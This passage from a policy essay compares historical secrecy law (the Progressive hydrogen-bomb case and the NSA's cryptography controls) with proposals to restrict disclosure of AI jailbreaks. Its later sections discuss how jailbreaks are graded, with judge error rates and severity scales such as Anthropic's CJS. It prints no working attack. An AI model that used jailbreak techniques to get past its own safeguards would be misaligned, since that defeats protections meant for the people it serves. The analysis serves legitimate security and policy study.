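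One defence witness observed that people who work with classified information may find it hard to judge what outsiders can deduce. The defence had a similar problem, because physicists who had read Morland's draft knew what to look for in the encyclopedia. DeVolpi and colleagues, including Postol, acknowledge that the draft contained a couple of concepts that had not occurred to them, although none of them had ever tried to design a hydrogen bomb. Rathjens had for years challenged his students to produce a workable design, and none had managed it.

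The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested that a panel of independent experts advise Warren. He declined because he thought it would only add opinions to those he already had. He decided the question from written statements, and neither side cross-examined the other's scientists. Some of the most senior government witnesses could not judge the physics themselves. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, for example, based his opinion on the other government affidavits.

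Dmitri Rotow, by then a researcher for the ACLU, soon found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it and a second report by mistake, and both had been available for several years. The two sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

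In June, Warren refused the request in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that an official mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, especially since the library had removed them once officials noticed the error. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had already read them. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, officials classified his opinion and would not let the defendants read it.

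Such a rule makes sense because one clerical error should not force a government to give up information that may still be secret. But it is a poor guide to how much danger remains, since a foreign physicist who had read the report knew what it contained, whatever its legal status. Warren also kept the injunction partly because nobody had shown that it had become ineffective, although the government was supposed to bear the burden of justifying it.

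### The value of delay and the disparity of risk

The magazine argued that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb sooner or later. Warren replied that delay could be valuable, and recalled that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. He also said that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction for about a year. An article that corrected such an oversight could save a weapons programme a lot of time.

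This is a sound reply to the claim that secrecy is pointless unless it lasts forever, but it doesn't show how much delay this secret caused. Few countries had the hydrogen bomb, which might have been because the design was secret, because the bomb was expensive to build, or because other countries didn't want one. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that Morland's article could only be the start of a development effort costing billions of dollars, and that most small countries would have no military use for a hydrogen bomb because ordinary atomic bombs were destructive enough.

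Warren's last argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He stopped the article because nobody could correct the second error.

Suppose that publication raises the chance of a catastrophe by *p*, that the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and that suppression causes a loss *S*. Restraint makes sense if *p* × *L* is greater than *S*. Warren compared *L* with *S* at length but did not estimate *p*, which his argument needs. If *L* is so large that any *p* above zero justifies restraint, the argument has no limit, and would justify suppressing Teller's encyclopedia article or a textbook that made some future bomb designer's work slightly easier.

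Warren did try to keep *S* small. The government wanted to delete only certain technical passages, and he saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. When they first read the draft, even DeVolpi and colleagues thought Morland could make his case against secrecy with much less detail. The editors disagreed because they believed the mystique surrounding the bomb itself kept the public out of the debate.

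Secrecy can also cause mistakes that are hard to reverse. DeVolpi and colleagues point to 1949, when officials debated in secret whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Several leading scientists advised against it, but their reasons stayed classified until 1974. An open debate might not have changed the decision. But if secrecy can contribute to decisions that important, a court cannot assume that the damage from suppression will always be reversible.

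### How the information came out

Warren expected the case to go to the Supreme Court, but no higher court ruled on his reasoning. The magazine asked the federal appeals court in Chicago to hear its appeal quickly. When the court refused, the magazine asked the Supreme Court to order a faster hearing. The justices refused on July 2, with two dissenting, because the magazine had lost any right to a quick appeal through its own delays in filing motions and briefs. The appeals court heard arguments on September 13. By then the government was making a new claim, that the First Amendment did not protect technical information at all.

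Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had pieced together his own hydrogen bomb design. As a hobby, he had been running a contest in which people submitted designs based on public information and he sent them to the Energy Department for clearance. The first person whose design the department classified would win. On August 27 Hansen described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to several newspapers. He had not seen Morland's article, but the House committee concluded that his letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data.

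The department classified the letter and tried to warn everyone who had received it. On September 15 the government obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the known recipients, published the letter. On September 17 the government said it would drop its cases against *The Progressive* and *The Daily Californian*. *The Harvard Crimson* reported that the Justice Department was still considering whether to prosecute anyone for violating the court orders.

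The appeals court then vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. In September 1980 the two sides ended the litigation with an agreement about the sealed court documents, and the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

Hansen's letter is the best evidence on whether outsiders could rediscover the secret. In March, a defence witness had predicted that another reporter working independently would soon find the same information, and Hansen came close to doing so within six months. But the evidence is imperfect, because he was working during a national controversy about the design and had corresponded with a physicist at a weapons laboratory.

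### What enforcement achieved

The lawsuit confirmed that Morland was largely right. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said publicly that the article correctly described the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb. Another government witness, Jack Rosengren, said it went further than any other publication in identifying the design used in American weapons. DeVolpi and colleagues were alarmed, because nobody could have been sure from public information alone that Morland was right. Officials normally avoided confirming or denying such articles for that reason. In April the Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain. The department classified their letter too, and seven newspapers printed it.

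To persuade a judge that the article was dangerous, the government had to show that it was accurate, though it could have kept more of that evidence in the closed hearings. The lawsuit also gave people a reason to look for the secret. Rotow searched the library for the magazine's side, and reporters at the *Milwaukee Sentinel* investigated the design because of the case. A month after his article appeared, Morland published corrections based partly on the library report and Hansen's letter, which made the final version more accurate than the draft the government had tried to stop.

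Without the lawsuit, the article would have appeared in the spring in a magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, and foreign weapons scientists would have had to judge it themselves. The lawsuit delayed publication by about half a year, but it also gave the article an official endorsement and months of publicity. Nobody knows whether any foreign programme benefited, and experts still dispute whether any new country has built a true hydrogen bomb since.

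The Energy Department counted the court orders in the two cases as a success for the Act. Representative Paul McCloskey told its officials in 1980 that the law had not worked, because it had not suppressed the information. The department was right that courts would issue orders under the Act. But the Act had applied to the *Press Connection* from the start, without an order, and the newspaper still published. The Act may still have deterred others. When McCloskey suggested that the threat of using the law mattered more than the law itself, a department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

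The case is a weak legal precedent because a single trial judge issued a temporary order, and the appeals court vacated it without deciding who was right. DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that the government welcomed this outcome because it let the government withdraw without a higher court rejecting the born-secret rule.

### How a jailbreak differs from a bomb design

Warren accepted that Morland's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, noting that the work takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. The comparison with troop movements fits a jailbreak better than it fit the article, since an attacker could use a jailbreak the same day. But the jailbreak immediately gives the attacker only the model's help. The attacker might be able to use malware right away, but with instructions for a chemical weapon would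 still have to find materials and carry out the work.

The possible loss from a universal jailbreak is also harder to state. Warren knew which weapon the article described, but a jailbreak can be used in many ways, and the harm depends on what the model can do and what the attacker wants. A court that borrowed his disparity argument would have to imagine the worst possible use, and could even more easily overlook how likely that use was.

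No fix can make a bomb design stop working, so every additional year of secrecy might help, whereas secrecy about a jailbreak matters mainly until the developer blocks it. This difference favours a short embargo for jailbreaks and gives little support to secrecy that lasts until an official decides to end it, except perhaps for techniques that still work after the fix or for open-weight models.

The possibility of repair also changes Warren's comparison of the two errors. Even if he was wrong to suppress Morland's article, doing so did not make the hydrogen bomb more dangerous. But if a court or a law wrongly stops a researcher from sharing a jailbreak with people who could fix it, the model stays vulnerable, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it in the meantime. Wrongful suppression could then lead to irreversible harm, as wrongful disclosure could.

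Official confirmation would matter less for a jailbreak string than it did for Morland's design. A foreign government could not test his diagrams without an expensive weapons programme, so Brown's statement gave it valuable information. Anyone can test a jailbreak string by typing it into the model. But attackers could still learn from a lawsuit which model to examine and, if the researcher had described only a general technique, that the technique was worth pursuing.

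## Controls on cryptography: secrecy orders, voluntary review and export licences

In October 1978, five months before the government sued *The Progressive*, Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave the first press interview in the agency's history. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Inman was worried that university researchers had begun to publish work on cryptography, the science of secret writing. He indicated that he would like the kind of authority over their work that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear research.

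Congress never gave it to him. Officials used a patent law, persuasion and export rules instead, and the dispute lasted more than 20 years. Like a jailbreak string, an encryption program is text that anyone with a computer can use at once, which is not true of a bomb design.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

A patent gives inventors temporary exclusive rights in return for disclosing how their inventions work. In 1917 Congress let the Patent Office keep inventions secret in wartime, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power to peacetime. The office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The Commissioner can point out that the invention is already public but cannot refuse to issue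 the order.

The House Committee on Government Operations criticised this standard in 1980 because it depends on an official's opinion. The ordinary classification rules of the time at least required officials to have a reasonable expectation of damage. Agency heads had delegated the decision to much lower-ranking officials. An inventor who disobeyed could get two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and could also lose the patent. The inventor could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified or tested the Act against the First Amendment. The armed services had requested more than 41,000 orders over the previous 40 years.

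Each order was supposed to lapse after a year unless the agency renewed it. But orders issued during a national emergency lasted as long as the emergency did, and the one that President Truman proclaimed in 1950 kept them in force until March 1979. Some orders therefore lasted longer than the need for secrecy. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. The Act provided for compensation, but inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. Inventors have difficulty proving what an invention would have earned when the law forbids them to show it to buyers.

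Unlike the born-secret rule, secrecy orders require an official to decide on each invention, and they apply only to people who seek a patent. In 1978 the NSA used them against two groups of private inventors.

In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus, received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had designed to keep intruders out of computers. The press took up his case. Inman then found that the material had already been published, so the NSA could not classify it. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers whom nobody in the agency could overrule.

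The second order covered a device for scrambling radio conversations, invented by Carl Nicolai and three others. Inman had set up a panel of senior staff to check such requests, and its members disagreed about this one. He approved the order himself, saying that when in doubt the agency should "err on the side of national security". Judge Warren reasoned similarly a few months later when he stopped the hydrogen bomb article. Neither secrecy order was still in force by March 1980, when the NSA had only seven, the newest from 1967.

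Inman thought the criticism over Davida was unfair. Davida had applied for a patent, he said, and nobody would have questioned the work if it had gone to an academic journal. This is an odd defence of the law, because it means the law restrained an inventor who applied for a patent but ignored one who published the same idea. A born-secret rule would close that gap. It would also make secrecy automatic, so there would be no individual decision to challenge and correct, as there was with Davida's order.

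### Review before publication

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes research. He warned that scientists who discussed their cryptographic work could face prosecution under the export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written as a private member of the society and that no NSA official had prompted the letter.

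The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) listed cryptographic devices as military equipment, alongside weapons. Anyone who wanted to export unclassified technical data about these devices needed a licence. Under a footnote, people who wanted to publish such data were responsible for getting the government's approval first.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, examined these rules for the President's science adviser. It concluded that they were unconstitutional to the extent that they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists and mathematicians. But it thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it came with precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

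Inman disagreed, citing *United States v. Edler Industries*, an appeals court decision from the same year about a company that had exported data on rocket and missile parts without a licence. The court read the rules as covering only data closely related to specific military items, and so saw no need to strike them down. The Office of Legal Counsel reviewed its opinion and stood by it, because blueprints for missile parts raise different questions from mathematical ideas. The government kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

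The NSA also tried to influence research through its funding. In 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much academic science, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had looked for such a rule two years earlier and found none. The foundation agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for technical comment but would not accept objections that the NSA refused to explain. In August 1980 the foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for part of his research, because the NSA wanted to fund that part. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

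Inman set out the case for control in a speech in January 1979. He argued that academic researchers might independently discover methods the NSA used to break foreign codes. If they published, foreign governments would realise their ciphers were weak and switch to better ones. Researchers might also publish the principles behind American systems, making them easier to attack. He wanted to restrict only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have to prove its case and get a court's approval, and it would compensate anyone who lost money. This proposal was much narrower than the nuclear rule he had spoken of three months earlier.

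The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought the two sides together in a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Davida, the NSA's chief lawyer Daniel Schwartz, and representatives of mathematical and computing societies. Schwartz asked the group to assume for the time being that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, because the evidence was secret. According to the group's co-chairman, Ira Michael Heyman, the NSA wanted to explore a system like the Atomic Energy Act's, preferably voluntary. In May 1980 the group voted seven to one to work out how a system of prior restraint might operate before deciding whether it was a good idea.

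Heyman's subcommittee produced a plan that September. Authors and publishers would voluntarily send the NSA any paper that fell within a narrow definition. If the NSA objected and could not settle the matter with the author, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. The director would choose two members and the President's science adviser the other three, and strict time limits would apply. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system of review, with Davida dissenting.

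Voluntary review could be effective even without such a plan. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped found the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that NSA officials had caused three articles to be withdrawn in the journal's first three years. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent the NSA a copy and asked for an answer within about two weeks. About three months later, someone called and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". He complied, though he said he would have liked "a decent reason".

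Deavours's account gives only one side, and the NSA may have had a reason it could not share. But the account shows the main weakness of voluntary review: authors cannot tell a necessary request from an overcautious one. The physicists who held back their fission papers in 1940 understood the danger themselves and ran the review committee, while cryptographers had to trust the NSA's judgment.

The House committee found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were "born classified". But it warned that if Congress did nothing, regulations or agreements like these might give cryptographic information that status.

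### When publication counts as export

Under the ITAR, showing technical data to a foreign national inside the United States counted as an export, whether on a factory visit or at a conference. Lawyers now call this a deemed export. The rules exempted published information, such as material sold at newsstands or freely available in public libraries.

Under these two provisions, published information was exempt, but publishing it for the first time might itself be an illegal export. The State Department tried to clarify the rules in February 1980, explaining that researchers did not need approval to publish in the United States but did need it to present controlled data to foreigners. Basic mathematics was exempt, but algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" were not. An American could therefore publish such an algorithm in a journal that foreigners could buy, but needed permission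 to explain it to a foreign colleague before publication.

The Commerce Department had similar rules for civilian technology. That same month it made the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The Chinese scientists were already on their way and officials let them attend, but every foreign participant had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

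Weeks earlier, the same department had advised Congress against monitoring scientific publications. By its count, Americans had produced about 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978. It found that reading about a technology was usually a poor way to acquire it without contact with the people who knew how it worked. It expected monitoring to cost a lot and achieve little, and thought scientists might avoid sensitive subjects if they knew officials were watching.

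That finding makes sense for something like a manufacturing process, which takes skill to reproduce. It is less true of software, because someone who obtains a working program needs no help from its author. Davida told Congress in 1980 that cheap microprocessors could turn an almost abstract idea into an encryption machine overnight.

The internet made cryptography much harder to control. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Adam Back, a British cryptographer, mocked the export rules by writing a strong encryption method in a few lines of code, which protesters printed on T-shirts. They said an American who let a foreigner read the shirt might be exporting a munition.

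### The same code on paper and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, tested the rules by asking the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book prints the source code for several encryption methods. People write and read programs as source code, which other software converts into instructions a computer can run. The department replied that he could export the book without a licence. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article" and needed a licence.

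Karn sued and lost. The trial judge, Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list, though Karn could still argue that the control violated the Constitution. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. Officials were worried that foreign targets would use the program to hide their messages and did not object to any idea it expressed, so Richey applied the more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test a restriction can stand if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and limits speech no more than it has to.

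Karn replied that the code was already available abroad, and that the NSA could break some of the methods anyway. Richey refused to consider these arguments, because the President had decided that the spread of encryption would harm the country and Richey thought courts should not second-guess a judgement about foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because copying code from a page takes time and effort. He did not decide whether the government could have controlled the book, since it had not tried to.

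Treating printed code differently from electronic code has some logic, because fewer people will use code that is harder to use. But only one person abroad has to type or scan it, and everyone else can copy the result. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of PGP's source code that had left the United States legally. Many jailbreak strings are short enough to retype in minutes, so a secrecy rule would achieve almost nothing unless it also applied to books and newspapers.

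In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. An appeals court sent the lawsuit back for reconsideration under the new rules without overturning Richey's ruling. When the Commerce Department reviewed the disk, its official James Lewis cited that ruling to support the view that the new rules were also constitutional.

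### Bernstein, Junger and whether code is speech

The new rules no longer treated civilian encryption as a weapon, but they still required a licence to export it. They also counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the person took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. The rules exempted other software that was already public or available from foreign suppliers, but not encryption software. Printed code remained exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

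Daniel Bernstein had already gone to court over the earlier version. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. He thought this was absurd, because a programmer could easily build an encryption system from a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. The source code left out the hash function, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added one. The State Department still told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper about the method. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

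District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein, first against the ITAR and then against the Commerce Department's rules. In May 1999 an appeals court in San Francisco upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint on speech.

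Fletcher found two main defects in the export licensing rules. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which gave them almost unlimited discretion. An applicant could also wait indefinitely, because the department had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal.

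The government argued that code deserves less protection because it can make a computer do something. Fletcher rejected this argument because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that should not give the government power to censor speech. Her example resembles a jailbreak, which is often ordinary language that changes what a machine does.

She kept the holding narrow. She did not decide that all software is speech, or address object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. She also did not decide how strictly courts should judge a licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country, so she did not have to apply the exception that Warren had used against *The Progressive*.

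Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought most people who obtain encryption code simply want to encrypt their messages. He regarded the code as a tool for building a machine. He would have overturned the general ruling against the regulations but left Bernstein free to argue that they were unconstitutional in his own case.

Fletcher's opinion lasted less than five months. On September 30, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the Commerce Department changed its rules again to let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the department where to find it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein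 v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court dismissed the case that April and sent it back to the trial court. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he never got another appeals ruling.

A decision in an Ohio case did survive. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department ruled that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but an electronic copy might need one. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried whether he could admit foreign students to his class.

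The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought encryption code was too functional to count as protected speech. On April 4, 2000, an appeals court in Cincinnati unanimously reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts consider the code's practical effects later, when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Martin wrote that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would actually reduce it, which was much more than Richey had demanded.

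Martin did not decide whether the government could meet that standard. He acknowledged that national security can outweigh free speech, but found the evidence before him inconclusive. He sent the case back for the trial judge to decide first whether Junger was entitled to challenge the new, looser rules. After two decades of argument, the courts had still not decided whether the government could require a licence to publish cryptographic research.

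### What delay was worth

The intelligence agencies could benefit if controls kept some foreign targets using weak ciphers for a few more years, so they never had to show that controls would keep strong encryption from everyone. In Karn's case the government argued that encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to hide information vital to national security. Richey thought it undeniable that these targets would have more products to choose from without controls. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which American publications had caused the loss of vital information.

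He could not describe those cases in public, so outsiders could not judge how often this happened or how much it mattered. The House committee was wary of such claims. It recalled that in the Pentagon Papers case the government had brought a judge a decoded North Vietnamese message as its gravest example of a dangerous secret, and a reporter in the room thought he had seen the text before.

Some of Inman's statements also weakened the case for secrecy. He testified that the government had already examined every idea the public researchers had produced, usually some years earlier. If so, people without access to the NSA's work were rediscovering its results. He worried more about how far the public researchers would get in ten years, but researchers in other countries could make the same progress.

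Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who helped invent public-key cryptography, argued that the agencies had misjudged the national interest. The United States relied on computers more than its rivals did, he said, so weak encryption exposed American banks, companies and citizens more than it exposed foreign governments. His main example was the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and which many businesses also used. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had persuaded IBM, which designed it, that a shorter key would be enough. A shorter key gives an attacker fewer possibilities to try, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a key in under three days.

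The historian David Kahn, who also testified in 1980, thought that policing ideas would do the nation much more harm than good. He had pointed out that most military and diplomatic networks already used ciphers unbreakable in practice. If that was right, controls on published research did little to weaken the best-protected foreign communications, but they made businesses and private citizens wait longer for good protection.

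Neither side measured the effect it described. The agencies kept their evidence secret, and the harm to the public was spread over millions of users who did not know what better encryption they might have had. Hellman's side had the stronger argument about the long run, because ordinary life came to depend increasingly on secure communication. But that doesn't prove every year of delay was a mistake, since the NSA may have learned important things in the meantime.

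### From encryption to jailbreaks

Hellman's argument does not transfer directly to jailbreaks, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a jailbreak mainly defeats a protection. Restricting encryption leaves its users exposed, but nobody needs a working jailbreak string to keep a bank account safe, and most people lose nothing if they never see one. The case for restricting a jailbreak string is therefore stronger than the case for restricting PGP was.

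Research on breaking ciphers, which the export rules also covered, is a closer comparison to jailbreak research. Cryptographers learn whether a cipher is safe by letting other people attack it. Fletcher noted that source code helps reviewers do this because they can build a working version and test it. Developers and outside researchers test AI safeguards in the same way, and a company can learn about weaknesses in its own safeguards from a technique that defeats another company's.

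The NSA also wanted secrecy because publishing the flaws in foreign ciphers would prompt their owners to fix them, and the agency wanted to keep reading the messages. A government concerned with AI safety would want jailbreaks fixed, so it would not share this reason for secrecy unless it hoped to exploit them itself.

Deemed-export rules would make jailbreaks harder to fix. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and a jailbreak that works on several models may have to be fixed by teams in more than one country. If showing a jailbreak to a foreign colleague counted as an export, a company might need a licence before its own engineers could discuss the flaw, and a dangerous system could remain open to attack while they waited. Junger had the same worry about teaching foreign students, but a delay to his class would not have created that risk.

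## Can the restricted class be defined in advance?

A born-secret rule would bind people before any official had looked at what they found, so they would have to be able to apply the definition alone. Someone who gets a surprising answer from a chatbot may not know whether they have found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for one question, or a request the developer never meant to block. By contrast, people who wrote encryption programs in the 1990s knew that they had done so, even if they disagreed with officials about whether they needed an export licence.

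### Subject and effect

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject. A physicist who works out how a hydrogen bomb might function can tell, without building one, that the work concerns weapon design. The definition covers a lot of harmless information, and Fermi still struggled to know what he could teach, but the subject of a calculation doesn't change from year to year.

A text is a jailbreak only because of how a particular model responds to it. It can be on any subject and might look like a story, a piece of code or a polite question, so people can identify it as a jailbreak only by testing it.

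Congress could define the class by subject, such as "all data concerning methods of bypassing AI safeguards". Jailbreak researchers would know that the definition applied to them. But it would also cover years of published research and the examples developers use to train their classifiers, and it would arguably miss an ordinary sentence that happens to work as a jailbreak, if its author had never thought about safeguards.

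A list of known methods might be a compromise. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, wants to classify jailbreaks by how they work. It argues that grouping them by outcome produces labels that can change from one run to the next, so other organisations cannot reproduce the results and auditors have little reason to trust them. A good list would make testing more consistent, but a method on it may still work on one model and fail on another.

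Test results also depend on the grader. *JADES* (2025) introduces a grading method that splits a harmful question into smaller ones, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. Its developers regraded five popular attacks on four models and found that earlier graders had substantially overestimated success. One attack's success rate fell from 93% to 69%. A law restricting any attack with a success rate above 80% would have covered this one under the old grading but not under the new.

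Automated graders can make many mistakes. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark used a language model as its judge, with a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. Suppose these are the shares of unsafe and safe answers it misjudges, and someone tries 1,000 candidate strings once each, of which 50 work. The judge would flag about 41 of the 50, but it would also flag about 282 of the 950 that failed. Repeated tests and human reviewers would remove many of these errors, but a hobbyist is unlikely to have either.

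Even a perfect grader would need to know what the model is supposed to refuse, and the developer decides that. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it has no objection in principle to the model finding easier ones. What the model should refuse therefore changes when a competitor releases a better model, and also when Anthropic changes its policy. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Some requests that once needed a jailbreak may now be ordinary use. If a statute defined jailbreaks by what safeguards should block, a company could change the scope of a criminal law by adjusting a classifier.

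### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A law could avoid some of these problems by restricting jailbreaks according to how much harm they make possible. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for measuring this, developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. It has five levels, which run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, up to CJS-4, for critical ones. Low, medium and high lie in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

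The level depends on scores on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is as good as a domain expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
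| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs once they have the technique | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or almost anyone could find it |

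Assessors score capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever the other axes would have shown. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level:

*total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability*

Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it, and assessors may use others. A jailbreak might produce one extremely dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer might have no way to fix it soon. Or the jailbreak might be much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

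Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

The scale suits a developer's security team that has to decide which report to deal with first, but a lone finder would have trouble using it. To score capability gain, the finder needs to know what other tools can do and whether the output would help an expert. The score should also be lower if only some of the output works and it takes an expert to tell which parts. A finder without that expertise would have to consult an expert, and showing them the jailbreak might be a crime under a born-secret rule. To score breadth, the finder has to try the jailbreak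 on many harmful tasks, so the law would give people a reason to produce additional dangerous material to learn their legal position.

Discoverability causes another problem, because a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since attackers can already use the public one. But if a secrecy law applied only above a certain total score, it would be most likely to cover jailbreaks that were no longer secret. A confidential finding might stay below the threshold until someone published it. Congress could fix this by leaving discoverability out or by scoring every finding as if it were already public, but either change would require new thresholds.

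The same jailbreak can be rated differently on other scales. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on breadth across vendors and models, 30% on flexibility across subjects and 30% on the danger of the output. Capability gain is not a separate factor. A jailbreak that worked on every company's models and produced dangerous but widely available instructions could score close to 10 with 0DIN and still be CJS-0. One that worked only on the world's most capable hacking model would lose up to four points with 0DIN, but its CJS rating would not fall.

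The industry may agree on one standard. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a system in November for rating jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws. An agreed scale would settle which definition the law should use, but finders would still have to test their jailbreaks to apply it.

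Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, a severity score used in software security, and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams use both alongside CVSS because a severity score alone doesn't determine the right response. A born-secret rule based on a severity score would impose secrecy on the basis of that score alone.

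### How Log4Shell loses its rating

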